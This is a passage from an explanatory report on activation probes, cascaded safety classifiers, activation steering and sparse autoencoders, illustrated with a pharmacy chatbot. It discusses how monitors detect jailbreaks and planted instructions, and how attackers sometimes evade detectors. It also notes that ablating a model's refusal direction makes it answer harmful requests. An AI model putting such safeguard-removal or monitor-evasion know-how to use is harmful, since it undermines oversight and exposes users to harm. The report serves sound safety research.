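| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
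| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Weighted error | 6.18% | 5.35% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

Kramár and colleagues' results table doesn't support their claim that one of their probes outperforms every prompted model. The best probes trained on short texts had weighted errors between 2.50% and 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash, 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The margins of error are wide, so the team's other description, "comparable", is fair. More importantly, the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

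These results may understate how well a linear probe can perform. On a separate collection of datasets, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while earlier researchers had reached 0.94 with ordinary logistic regression. The team attributes the gap to its training set-up, which it had tuned for larger probes. That wouldn't explain why the linear probe missed 99% of long attacks, since the attention probe had nearly the same problem.

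The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point for training. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. This usually lowered the error by less than a percentage point, whereas replacing the mean-pooled probe with the best design lowered it by about four points. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. It produced something like MultiMax without having been given that design, and its final design did about as well as the researchers' own.

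Their cascade uses two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower one, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and asks a Gemini model about anything in between. Its cost is easy to estimate:

cost of cascade ≈ cost of probe + share of prompts sent on × cost of larger model

The cascade had its lowest error when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. Even a version that cost about a fiftieth as much to run as Flash had a lower error than Flash alone. The cascade can beat Flash because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong, especially when the probe's score is extreme. But most points on the cost curve have overlapping margins of error, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

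These results informed Google's deployment of cyberattack-detection probes in the public versions of Gemini. The study covers only user inputs, and the team leaves probes on the model's replies for later work.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic had been protecting its models with Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained to recognise requests and replies about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were effective, but according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they raised computing costs by 23.7% and caused the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

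*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement, in which a linear probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The threshold can be low because passing it only triggers a second check.

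A probe that scores unfinished replies is harder to train, because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for the shared opening towards 50%. The researchers therefore weight the penalty toward the tokens with the highest scores, so a low score on a harmless opening adds almost nothing to it. They also average scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, so that one odd token doesn't stop a reply.

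The probe uses activations from every layer, which worked better in tests than using only a few layers. The researchers estimate that an all-layer probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would still take only about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the normal service. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At 100 million exchanges a day, 5.5 million would go to the classifier and 50,000 would be flagged. Reviewing every flagged exchange for one minute would take about 100 full-time reviewers. At the earlier rate of 0.38%, there would be 380,000 flags, which would take nearly 800 reviewers.

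The 0.05% includes any correct alarms, so the rate of wrong alarms is at most about 0.05%. At that flag rate, the pharmacy would get 500 alarms per million messages. If 95 of them were for the dangerous messages, almost one alarm in five would be correct, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the monitor that flagged 1% of harmless messages.

Cunningham and colleagues say the new system uses 40 times less compute, but they are comparing it with another system of their own. Their measurements of four systems show that this other system used more compute than the one Anthropic had published before.

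| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The factor of 40 is the drop from 150 to 3.5. The reduction is a factor of about 29 relative to the last generation and a factor of 8 relative to the cascade without a probe. Only the factor of 8 measures the probe's contribution. The rest came from using a cascade, newer classifier models and more efficient software. The researchers also mention a factor of 100, but this compares a probe and classifier with the same classifier running on every exchange in a fixed set of test attacks.

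Two changes account for the factor of 8. In the cascade without a probe, a small language model screened all traffic and used about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe that uses almost no compute leaves 23% of the original total, which reduces it from 27.8 to 6.4. The probe also passes on only 5.5% of traffic, compared with about 10% for the old screen, which reduces the total further to 3.5.

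Anthropic's figure of about 1% added computing also fits, because 3.5% of the original 23.7% is 0.8%. The 1% figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, and the classifier would add a larger percentage to a model that needs less computing to run.

Refusals probably fell by much less than the 87% in Anthropic's announcement. That figure compares the new rate, 0.05%, with the 0.38% that Anthropic published for the first version. When Cunningham and colleagues remeasured the previous generation, they got 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third. The single classifier that reads the whole exchange and the cascade without a probe both refused slightly less than the system with the probe. The probe greatly reduced the computation the safeguard needs, but there is no sign that it reduced false alarms.

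It isn't clear that the probe made the system harder to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the cascade without a probe, and one weakness is too few to establish a difference. Determined attackers still sometimes get past detectors of this kind, and Anthropic says no AI system on the market has a perfectly robust defence. There is better evidence that the probe and the classifier complement each other. On a set of about 7,000 earlier attacks, their scores agreed less than those of two language-model classifiers did, and together they let fewer attacks through than either did alone.

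Anthropic has since used the same design for the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Opus 5, according to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products. But not every safeguard has a flag rate as low as 0.05%. Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Claude Fable 5's safeguards hand about 5% of requests over to an Opus model. Those safeguards cover biology, cybersecurity and the development of frontier AI models, and they may not all rely on probes. The higher rate probably has more to do with how broad the forbidden subjects are and how cautious Anthropic wants to be than with the quality of the detectors.

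### New kinds of text and new versions of the model

The long prompts in Google DeepMind's study are an example of distribution shift. Training on long prompts reduced the attention probe's weighted error from 3.53% to 2.38%, but it cost 22 times as much. If each token's activation has 8,192 two-byte numbers, a million-token prompt produces 16 gigabytes of activations at a single layer, so a training set quickly exceeds the processors' memory. Probes designed to pick out the highest-scoring passages got most of this benefit when trained only on short texts.

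New texts can differ in more than length. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that tens to hundreds of labelled examples are enough to train a linear probe, and that these examples are almost always synthetic. The study compared probes for three properties: high stakes, harm to a person and failure to follow an instruction. Within any one kind of conversation, the probes learned about equally fast. Training on one kind transferred to another almost fully for high stakes, less for harm and least for instructions. The pharmacy should therefore worry less about the total number of labelled examples than about whether they include customers who write about children, about two medicines at once, or in another language.

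Updating a model can also make its probes less reliable. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small open models, then updated the models in twelve ways without retraining the probes. Compressing the models to make them cheaper to run lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the technique. Probes for private information were the most fragile and probes for refusal the least.

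Most of the lost information was still in the activations, but in a different direction. Realigning the new activations with the old ones requires no new labels, and in a targeted test it repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The repair takes little effort, but a company has to notice the problem first, so the pharmacy would have to retest its probes whenever it fine-tuned the chatbot. Duan recommends making this retesting the default.

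A model's activations vary slightly with the number of requests in a batch and the precision of the arithmetic, but these differences rarely change a probe's verdict. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes under one configuration and ran them under others, and only 0.076% of the verdicts on prompts changed.

### What the labels measure

A probe learns whatever property its labels capture, and a high test score doesn't show that this is the intended one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* used GPT-4o to label both the training and the test data, so its probes may have partly learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of it, more often than the human labellers agreed with one another (77.6%). This is reassuring about the labels, though the disagreement among the human labellers also shows that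 "high stakes" is a vague concept.

Some of the probe's mistakes suggest it had learned something close, but not identical, to the intended property. It gave a high score to someone who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and a low one once the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Jokes about serious matters lowered its scores.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that a probe can have an AUROC of 0.998 without identifying malicious content. For example, a probe might be meant to protect an AI agent from web pages with malicious instructions. If every malicious page in the data contains an instruction and no harmless page does, the probe can get a nearly perfect score by detecting instructions in general. In use, it would then also flag harmless pages that contain instructions, such as recipes. To discover this flaw, engineers have to include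 such pages in the test, as Google DeepMind did with its harmless security questions.

Labels also limit a probe to properties that somebody thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many features without using labels, so detectors built on those features may partly avoid this limit. McKenzie and colleagues still used ordinary probes because of doubts about how reliable the features are.

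### Who can get at the activations

Google and Anthropic can run probes on their own models. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet receives the model's text but not its activations, and would have to run a model with open weights to build a probe. Outside auditors have the same problem unless the developer gives them access to the activations.

One way around this is to run the text through a small open model and probe that model instead. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested this for instructions planted in the material an agent reads, using Qwen3-8B to process records of other models at work. The results suggest that the approach could work for closed models. But running the stand-in requires extra computation, about 16 billion operations per token, which is as much as any other monitor of its size.

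*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a monitor loses without the original activations, using four open models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. The monitors had to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or a planted instruction. They were more elaborate than linear probes and could use the model's activations for the whole conversation. Some received the activations from the run that produced the answer. Others received activations from the same model as it reread the conversation after it had been reformatted, paraphrased, or given an added system prompt.

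On the questions with a user's hint, monitors that used the original activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The best monitors that used activations from a rereading scored at most 0.014 lower in any experiment. Paraphrasing the text lowered the AUROC to between 0.87 and 0.91. Most of the information these monitors needed was therefore in the text, as long as the same model read it, and the original run added a little. For tasks like these, the main advantage of a probe on live activations is that it takes less compute.

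The exceptions are cases where a small change of wording would have changed what the model did. In these cases, Oldfield and colleagues found that using the original activations helped notably more. This makes sense, because a monitor that rereads a paraphrase then processes a run in which the model would have behaved differently. Such cases may be a small share of all conversations, but they include the ones where the text alone is the poorest guide to what the model will do.

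## Changing behaviour by editing activations

A probe multiplies an activation by a direction without changing the activation. Steering uses the same kind of direction to change the activation while the model runs, which changes the input to later layers. The weights stay the same, and an operator can adjust the edit's strength or turn it off between replies.

### From contrasting examples to a direction

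Suppose the pharmacy chain wants its chatbot to stop agreeing with customers who play down serious symptoms. Engineers write two replies to each of a set of messages, one that warns the customer and one that goes along with them. They run both sets through the model, save the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract:

d = mean activation for warning replies − mean activation for agreeable replies

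Dividing d by its length gives v, a direction of length 1. While the chatbot writes, the software replaces each activation h at that layer with

new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α pushes the chatbot towards agreeing. Instead of averaging to get v, engineers can train it or take it from a sparse autoencoder. They can also edit single neurons. The arithmetic is similar in each case.

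A toy example with two numbers per activation shows what goes wrong as α grows. The first number measures how strongly the reply warns the customer, and the second measures how readily it accepts the customer's correct claims. The warning examples average (3, 1) and the agreeable ones (−1, 4), because the people who wrote the warnings also conceded less. The difference is (4, −3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, −0.6). A new message gives h = (−1, 3).

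| α | New h | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 3) | Plays down the symptom, accepts the correct facts |
| 2 | (0.6, 1.8) | Warns mildly, accepts the correct facts |
| 5 | (3, 0) | Warns strongly, ignores the correct facts |
| 8 | (5.4, −1.8) | Warns very strongly, disputes the correct facts |

The engineers wanted to change only the first number, but their examples also differed in the second, so v changes both. Better-matched examples would reduce this problem, but a large edit would still cause another. Even if v were exactly (1, 0), an α of 8 would turn (−1, 3) into (7, 3). Models rescale activations before each component uses them. If the rescaling brings the length to 1, the edit lowers the rescaled second number from 0.95 to 0.39, even though it adds nothing to that number directly.

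### Removing a direction or limiting it

Adding the same amount to every token ignores how much of the behaviour is already there. Other edits depend on the score h·v. Directional ablation is the erasure test for whether a model uses some information, put to work as a control. With v of length 1, it subtracts (h·v)v from h, which sets the score to zero. Zero may be an unusual score for the model, however. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, describe a variant that moves the score to m, the average for texts without the behaviour:

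new h = h − (h·v)v + mv

Capping changes the activation only if its score leaves a chosen range. To stop the score from falling below a threshold τ, the software computes

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

This again requires v to have length 1, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies. If the score is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the score is below τ, the edit adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. In the toy example with τ = 1, the activation (−1, 3) has a score of −2.6, so the edit adds 3.6v and gives (1.88, 0.84). A reply at (3, 1), which already warns the customer, has a score of 1.8 and stays the same. Plain addition with α = 5 would have moved it to (7, −2), making the chatbot start to dispute correct facts for no benefit.

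### Holding a model to its usual character

The best-known use of capping is in *The Assistant Axis* by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), who wanted to stop models from slipping out of their normal helpful character. They gave three open-weight models five different instructions for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and had them answer 240 questions under each instruction. They averaged the activations for each role. Then they took the mean for the model's ordinary answers and subtracted the mean over the roles it had fully adopted. This gives a direction at each layer, called the Assistant Axis, along which ordinary answers score high.

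In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the score stayed high when the model helped with coding and writing. It fell in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. A low score is not harmful in itself, since the roles of angel and demon are about equally far from the ordinary character but only the demon often gave harmful answers. Still, the score after one turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers on the next (between 0.39 and 0.52), and models near the ordinary end very rarely gave harmful answers.

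Lu and colleagues tested the cap on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the scores in their role-playing data, and applied the cap to every token at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They attacked the models with 1,100 prompts that told the model to play someone likely to help with a harmful request. They measured lost capability with benchmarks for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. The cap cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no measured loss of capability, and some settings raised the benchmark scores slightly.

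That is a good result for such a simple edit, but the 60% is a relative reduction. Without the cap, these attacks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model. If 80% succeeded before, 32% would still succeed with the cap. When the harmful questions came without a role to play, less than 5% succeeded. The team also chose the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these same attacks and benchmarks, so the cap would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

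The team also replayed a few long conversations with the cap on. In one, the uncapped Llama had endorsed a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested the user turn to other people. These cases were hand-picked, but they are closer than the attacks to what a pharmacy would worry about.

The benchmarks may also have missed the most likely side effect, which is duller creative writing. None of them tests fiction or role-play, and requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that lowered the score. The cap could therefore make a model worse for a novelist even if it steadies a pharmacy's chatbot. The models tested were also well short of the frontier at the time, and none reasoned before answering.

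### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

The pharmacy could instead add "never play down a customer's symptoms" to the chatbot's instructions, which takes a minute. AxBench, the 2025 benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods, made this comparison for 500 concepts on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to make the model work a given concept into its answers to unrelated questions. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept (C), relevance to the question (R) and fluency (F), and the benchmark combined the ratings with a harmonic mean:

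score = 3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly and ignore the question.

Simple steering did badly. HyperSteer, a 2025 method, narrowly outperformed prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports a larger margin over prompting with a method called A-PSR, and reprints the earlier scores beside its own.

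| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Fine-tuning with a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Steering, direction trained on examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Steering, difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Steering, sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Steering, vector generated by a second network (HyperSteer) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
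| Steering that imitates prompting (A-PSR) | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The idea behind A-PSR came from measuring what a prompt does inside the model. Heyman and Vandeputte ran the same reply through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations. The instruction changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. They therefore let the activation itself decide how hard to push:

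new h = h + α × max(0, h·w + b) × v

Training adjusts w, b and v so that the steered activations come close to the prompted ones. A-PSR does this at every layer. It did better than prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model its answers became noticeably less relevant.

An edit can damage more than relevance and fluency. In October, *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models, added tests of knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and averaged eleven kinds of damage into one number. A-PSR still expressed concepts more strongly than prompting, but every activation-editing method that did so also caused more damage overall than prompting.

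In their results for 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 points on the two-point scale but lowered relevance by 0.11. A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48.

The new methods have reversed AxBench's ranking on AxBench's own score, but the reversal disappears when damage is measured more fully. Steering can still be useful because its strength is adjustable, and at high settings it achieves effects that the prompts in the test did not. The average also weights the eleven kinds of damage equally, so a pharmacy that cares about truthfulness but not mathematics might rank the methods differently.

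The choice of task matters too. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises AxBench for taking its concepts from sparse-autoencoder features, which are often very narrow, and for sampling its questions instead of designing them to test particular concepts. Some evidence suggests that this may favour prompting. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) builds its edit from a set of directions instead of a single difference of means. This method did worse than prompting on AxBench, but on all three models tried it did better on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. A prompt can easily get a model to mention a topic but apparently does less to make it truthful, so an edit may have more to add there.

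Sparse autoencoders have also narrowed the gap with other methods. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to help choose and label the features, and came close to LoRA's score on AxBench, though LoRA itself scored below prompting.

Engineers can combine prompting with activation editing. Heyman and Vandeputte tested this on instructions about format, such as how to lay out an answer. On Gemma-2-9B, editing activations at a single layer as well as prompting raised compliance from 85.7% to 93.1% and left coherence almost unchanged. On Mistral-7B, compliance rose from 61.8% to 85.5%, but the coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

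### The same vector on different inputs

An average effect can hide many inputs on which steering does nothing or backfires. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B towards 36 behaviours, using multiple-choice questions with one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't. They measured how far steering moved the model's preference between the two:

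effect = (score of the wanted answer − score of the other) with steering − the same difference without it

The average effect was positive, but the preference moved the wrong way on about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual behaviours. A preference can move the wrong way without changing the answer, so this does not mean that a third of the answers got worse. But a vector that pushes a behaviour the wrong way on half of its inputs does not control that behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which adding the vector for some concepts had the opposite of the intended effect.

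Changing the wording of the training examples produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions but performed similarly. Performance depended much more on which behaviour was being steered. Each pair of examples gives its own difference in activations, and steering worked well when these differences pointed roughly the same way. When they pointed in very different directions, their average represented them poorly, and there may have been no single direction for the behaviour.

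This gives developers a quick check before deployment. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), computed vectors from random subsets of the training pairs and found that the vectors for easily steered behaviours stabilised with fewer pairs. The pharmacy's engineers could compute v separately from two halves of their examples and compare the results. If the two directions still differ with several hundred pairs, they should probably write a prompt instead. Braun's test covers only multiple-choice questions on one model from 2023, so the figure of one third may not hold for newer models or longer answers.

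Yang and colleagues also tested edits built on English examples with questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On Gemma-2-2B, difference-of-means steering increased expression of the concept by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. The damage more than doubled in the other languages, with the loss of relevance rising from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Prompting lost 0.20 points of relevance in those languages and almost no fluency. A pharmacy that checked only whether its steered chatbot still warned Spanish-speaking customers would miss the losses in relevance and fluency.

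Most published results also allow steering to be retuned for each situation, an advantage that a deployed system lacks. According to *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), earlier benchmarks did not directly test whether an edit stays reliable in one fixed configuration. The pharmacy would have to pick one steering strength and use it for every customer.

### How far the strength can go

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to find a safe range of steering strengths. The company steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics, at strengths from −20 to 20. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions held up for all 29 features between −5 and 5. Outside that range, it dropped sharply, sometimes until the model was unusable.

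Even within that range, the effects were hard to predict from a feature's label. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature for concerns about immigration. But features for neutrality and multiple perspectives lowered bias scores on all nine dimensions of one test with little loss of capability. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

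Later studies have mostly confirmed the side effects, and they suggest that the safe range is less safe than it first appeared. In Yang and colleagues' tests, damage generally grew with the effect, though a few weak edits improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the direction of those edits removed or reversed the gains. Anthropic had found its range mainly by using knowledge questions, with ten noisy samples per question. Such a test could easily miss small losses on other tasks.

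Siu and colleagues looked for changes in other safety-related traits. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to reduce refusals, bias or false statements, using five methods, then measured everything they hadn't meant to change. If x₁ to x_k are the changes on k unrelated tests, their measure of side effects is

entanglement = √((x₁² + … + x_k²) / k)

Changes of 0, 10 and −20 percentage points give a score of about 13 points. The measure counts improvements as much as losses, so it shows how unpredictable an edit is and only indirectly how harmful it is.

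In their standard set-up, the researchers discarded any edit that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. All five methods still had substantial side effects. Scores for social behaviour, which includes flattering the user and favouring particular brands, fell by up to 76%. Steering against false statements shifted one model's political views 25% to the right and another's 28% to the left, a side effect that developers trying to make a chatbot more factual might not think to test for.

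In the same study, the most effective edit was removing the direction for refusal, which made models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have declined. The researchers didn't benchmark adding the direction, because earlier work had found that this makes a model refuse everything. Anyone with a model's weights can therefore use steering to remove a safeguard more easily than a developer can use it to strengthen one. Capping partly avoids this problem because it leaves typical activations unchanged.

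Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much capability models lose when steered with Goodfire's Auto Steer, a commercial tool. A user describes a behaviour in plain language, and the tool picks sparse-autoencoder features and sets their strengths. The team requested 14 behaviours, such as being funny or concise, from two Llama models as they answered 171 exam questions.

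| | No steering | Prompting | Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B: behaviour score (out of 5) | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 |
| Llama 8B: coherence (out of 5) | 4.57 | 4.62 | 2.24 |
| Llama 8B: correct answers | 64% | 66% | 46% |
| Llama 70B: behaviour score (out of 5) | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Llama 70B: coherence (out of 5) | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 |
| Llama 70B: correct answers | 86% | 87% | 73% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting best balances changing behaviour with preserving accuracy. But prompting barely changed the larger model's behaviour, which partly explains why the model stayed accurate. A fairer comparison would weaken the edit until both methods changed behaviour equally. The team also marked answers wrong if they weren't in the required format, so some of the measured loss in accuracy came from formatting errors.

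Even allowing for this, the damage was large, and it depended on the request. Asking for concise answers left the smaller model at 61%. Asking for educational and accessible answers, which a pharmacy might want, took it down to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-option questions.

### The computing is cheap, the serving less so

In arithmetic, steering costs almost nothing. Adding αv at one layer takes 8,192 additions if activations have 8,192 numbers, out of the roughly 140 billion operations per token in a model with 70 billion parameters. A cap needs one pass to compute the score and another to apply the correction, about 33,000 operations per layer. At 16 layers, as in Llama's case, that makes

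16 × 4 × 8,192 ≈ 524,000 operations per token

or about one part in 270,000. A prompt is dearer by this measure, because the model has to read it. An instruction of 50 tokens takes about 7 trillion operations the first time, though a server can store the result and reuse it.

The work of setting up varies more between methods. When Yang and colleagues shrank the training set, difference-of-means steering kept much of its effect with only a few examples, but that effect was small to begin with. A-PSR needed more of the data. The Assistant Axis took 330,000 role-playing answers per model, though producing them mostly takes computing time. For any of these methods, the pharmacy would probably spend more on testing for side effects than on making the vector.

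Editing activations is also difficult to engineer in large models. These models don't fit on one graphics processor, so companies often use tensor parallelism, which gives each processor a part of every layer. The activations an engineer wants to edit may then be spread over several processors, and the software discards them as it runs. Editing is harder to fit into serving software than Khatri's probes were, because an edit has to happen before the next component runs, while a probe's reading can arrive late and still raise an alarm.

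Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built a system that can record or change activations during an ordinary run by wrapping chosen layers in code, without processing the text again. They tested it on five Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, split across four processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each.

Steering itself needs little memory, since v takes up about 16 kilobytes per layer. Recording needs far more. To store one activation per layer for a text of 1,500 tokens on the largest model, at two bytes per number, the system needs

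1,500 tokens × 8,192 numbers × 80 layers × 2 bytes ≈ 1.97 gigabytes

and about 5.9 gigabytes if it keeps the attention, MLP and layer outputs separately. The model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, so this is affordable for one conversation and would add up quickly for hundreds at once.

While recording, the system produced an average of 17 to 28.5 tokens per second, depending on the model, and 21 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Desai and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 41 times compared with an older tool, which reran the model for every layer and produced 0.6 tokens per second. They say that steering does not reduce throughput, but they give no timings for the same models without their code.

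One of their own results suggests a loss of speed. The 8-billion-parameter Llama ran at 23 tokens per second, hardly faster than the 70-billion-parameter one, although a model that much smaller should be far faster on the same hardware. Some fixed overhead, in the added code or the software around it, probably slowed it down.

The paper's figures need some caution. One caption still has a note to replace dummy values with measured results. A table lists steering at layers 35 and 62 of the smaller Llama, which has only 32 layers. The time for the same 1,500-token run is 61 seconds in one place and 75 in another. The system makes it plausible that engineers can edit a 70-billion-parameter model across four processors at a usable speed, but the paper gives no measurement of how much slower this is than serving the model normally, with many customers' requests in each batch.

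## Breaking a model into features and circuits

Probes and steering both start from a concept someone has already chosen. The pharmacy's engineers can build a direction for overdoses because they thought of overdoses. To find out what else their chatbot computes, they would have to divide the model into parts and work out what each part does.

The obvious parts to break a model into are its neurons, and each MLP contains thousands of them. A neuron computes one number from the incoming activation. The MLP multiplies that number by a fixed vector and adds the result to the activation. If every neuron stood for one concept, understanding a model would start with labelling its neurons.

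### Why one neuron may respond to several concepts

Early attempts to label neurons went badly. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's output. Neurons in image models were also hard to label. The best-known example, from the early image-recognition model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic.

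The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but three directions fit if they are 120 degrees apart. A concept present at strength 1 then gives each of the other two a score of −0.5, even though both are absent. With thousands of dimensions, a model can fit far more directions with much smaller overlaps. The false scores do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. This is usually the case, since a message about cough syrup, for example, has nothing to do with chess or Hebrew grammar.

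If this is right, each neuron takes part in many concepts, and labelling neurons is the wrong way to start. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though, because a model with as many neurons as concepts could still spread each concept over several neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to pull the overlapping concepts apart. Engineers save activations from one place in the model and train the autoencoder to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two halves, which the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* defines in much the same way as earlier work. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f with one strength for every feature:

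f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc has a row of weights for each feature, b_enc has a constant for each, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the strengths:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions. In the classic version, training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_k)

The squared distance between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features, and λ sets how strongly.

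Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features: "medicine" at (1, 0), "child" at (0, 1) and "children's medicine" at (0.6, 0.8). A customer's message gives x = (3, 4). With λ = 1 and b_dec = 0, some possible descriptions of it are:

| Features and strengths | Rebuilt activation | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 3, child 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
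| Children's medicine 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Children's medicine 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Training favours "children's medicine" with a strength of 4.5. This description is compact but has two faults. The first is that the strength should be 5, and the penalty has pushed it down. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the encoder to reduce the side effects of this penalty. The second fault is harder to fix. The model may well handle "medicine" and "child" separately, but the autoencoder merges them because that lowers the loss, which includes no reward for finding the parts that the model itself uses.

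Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so it is hard to say how often an autoencoder reconstructs activations well but learns the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. Although artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter here, the result means that a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that a dictionary contains the true features.

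### From features to a circuit

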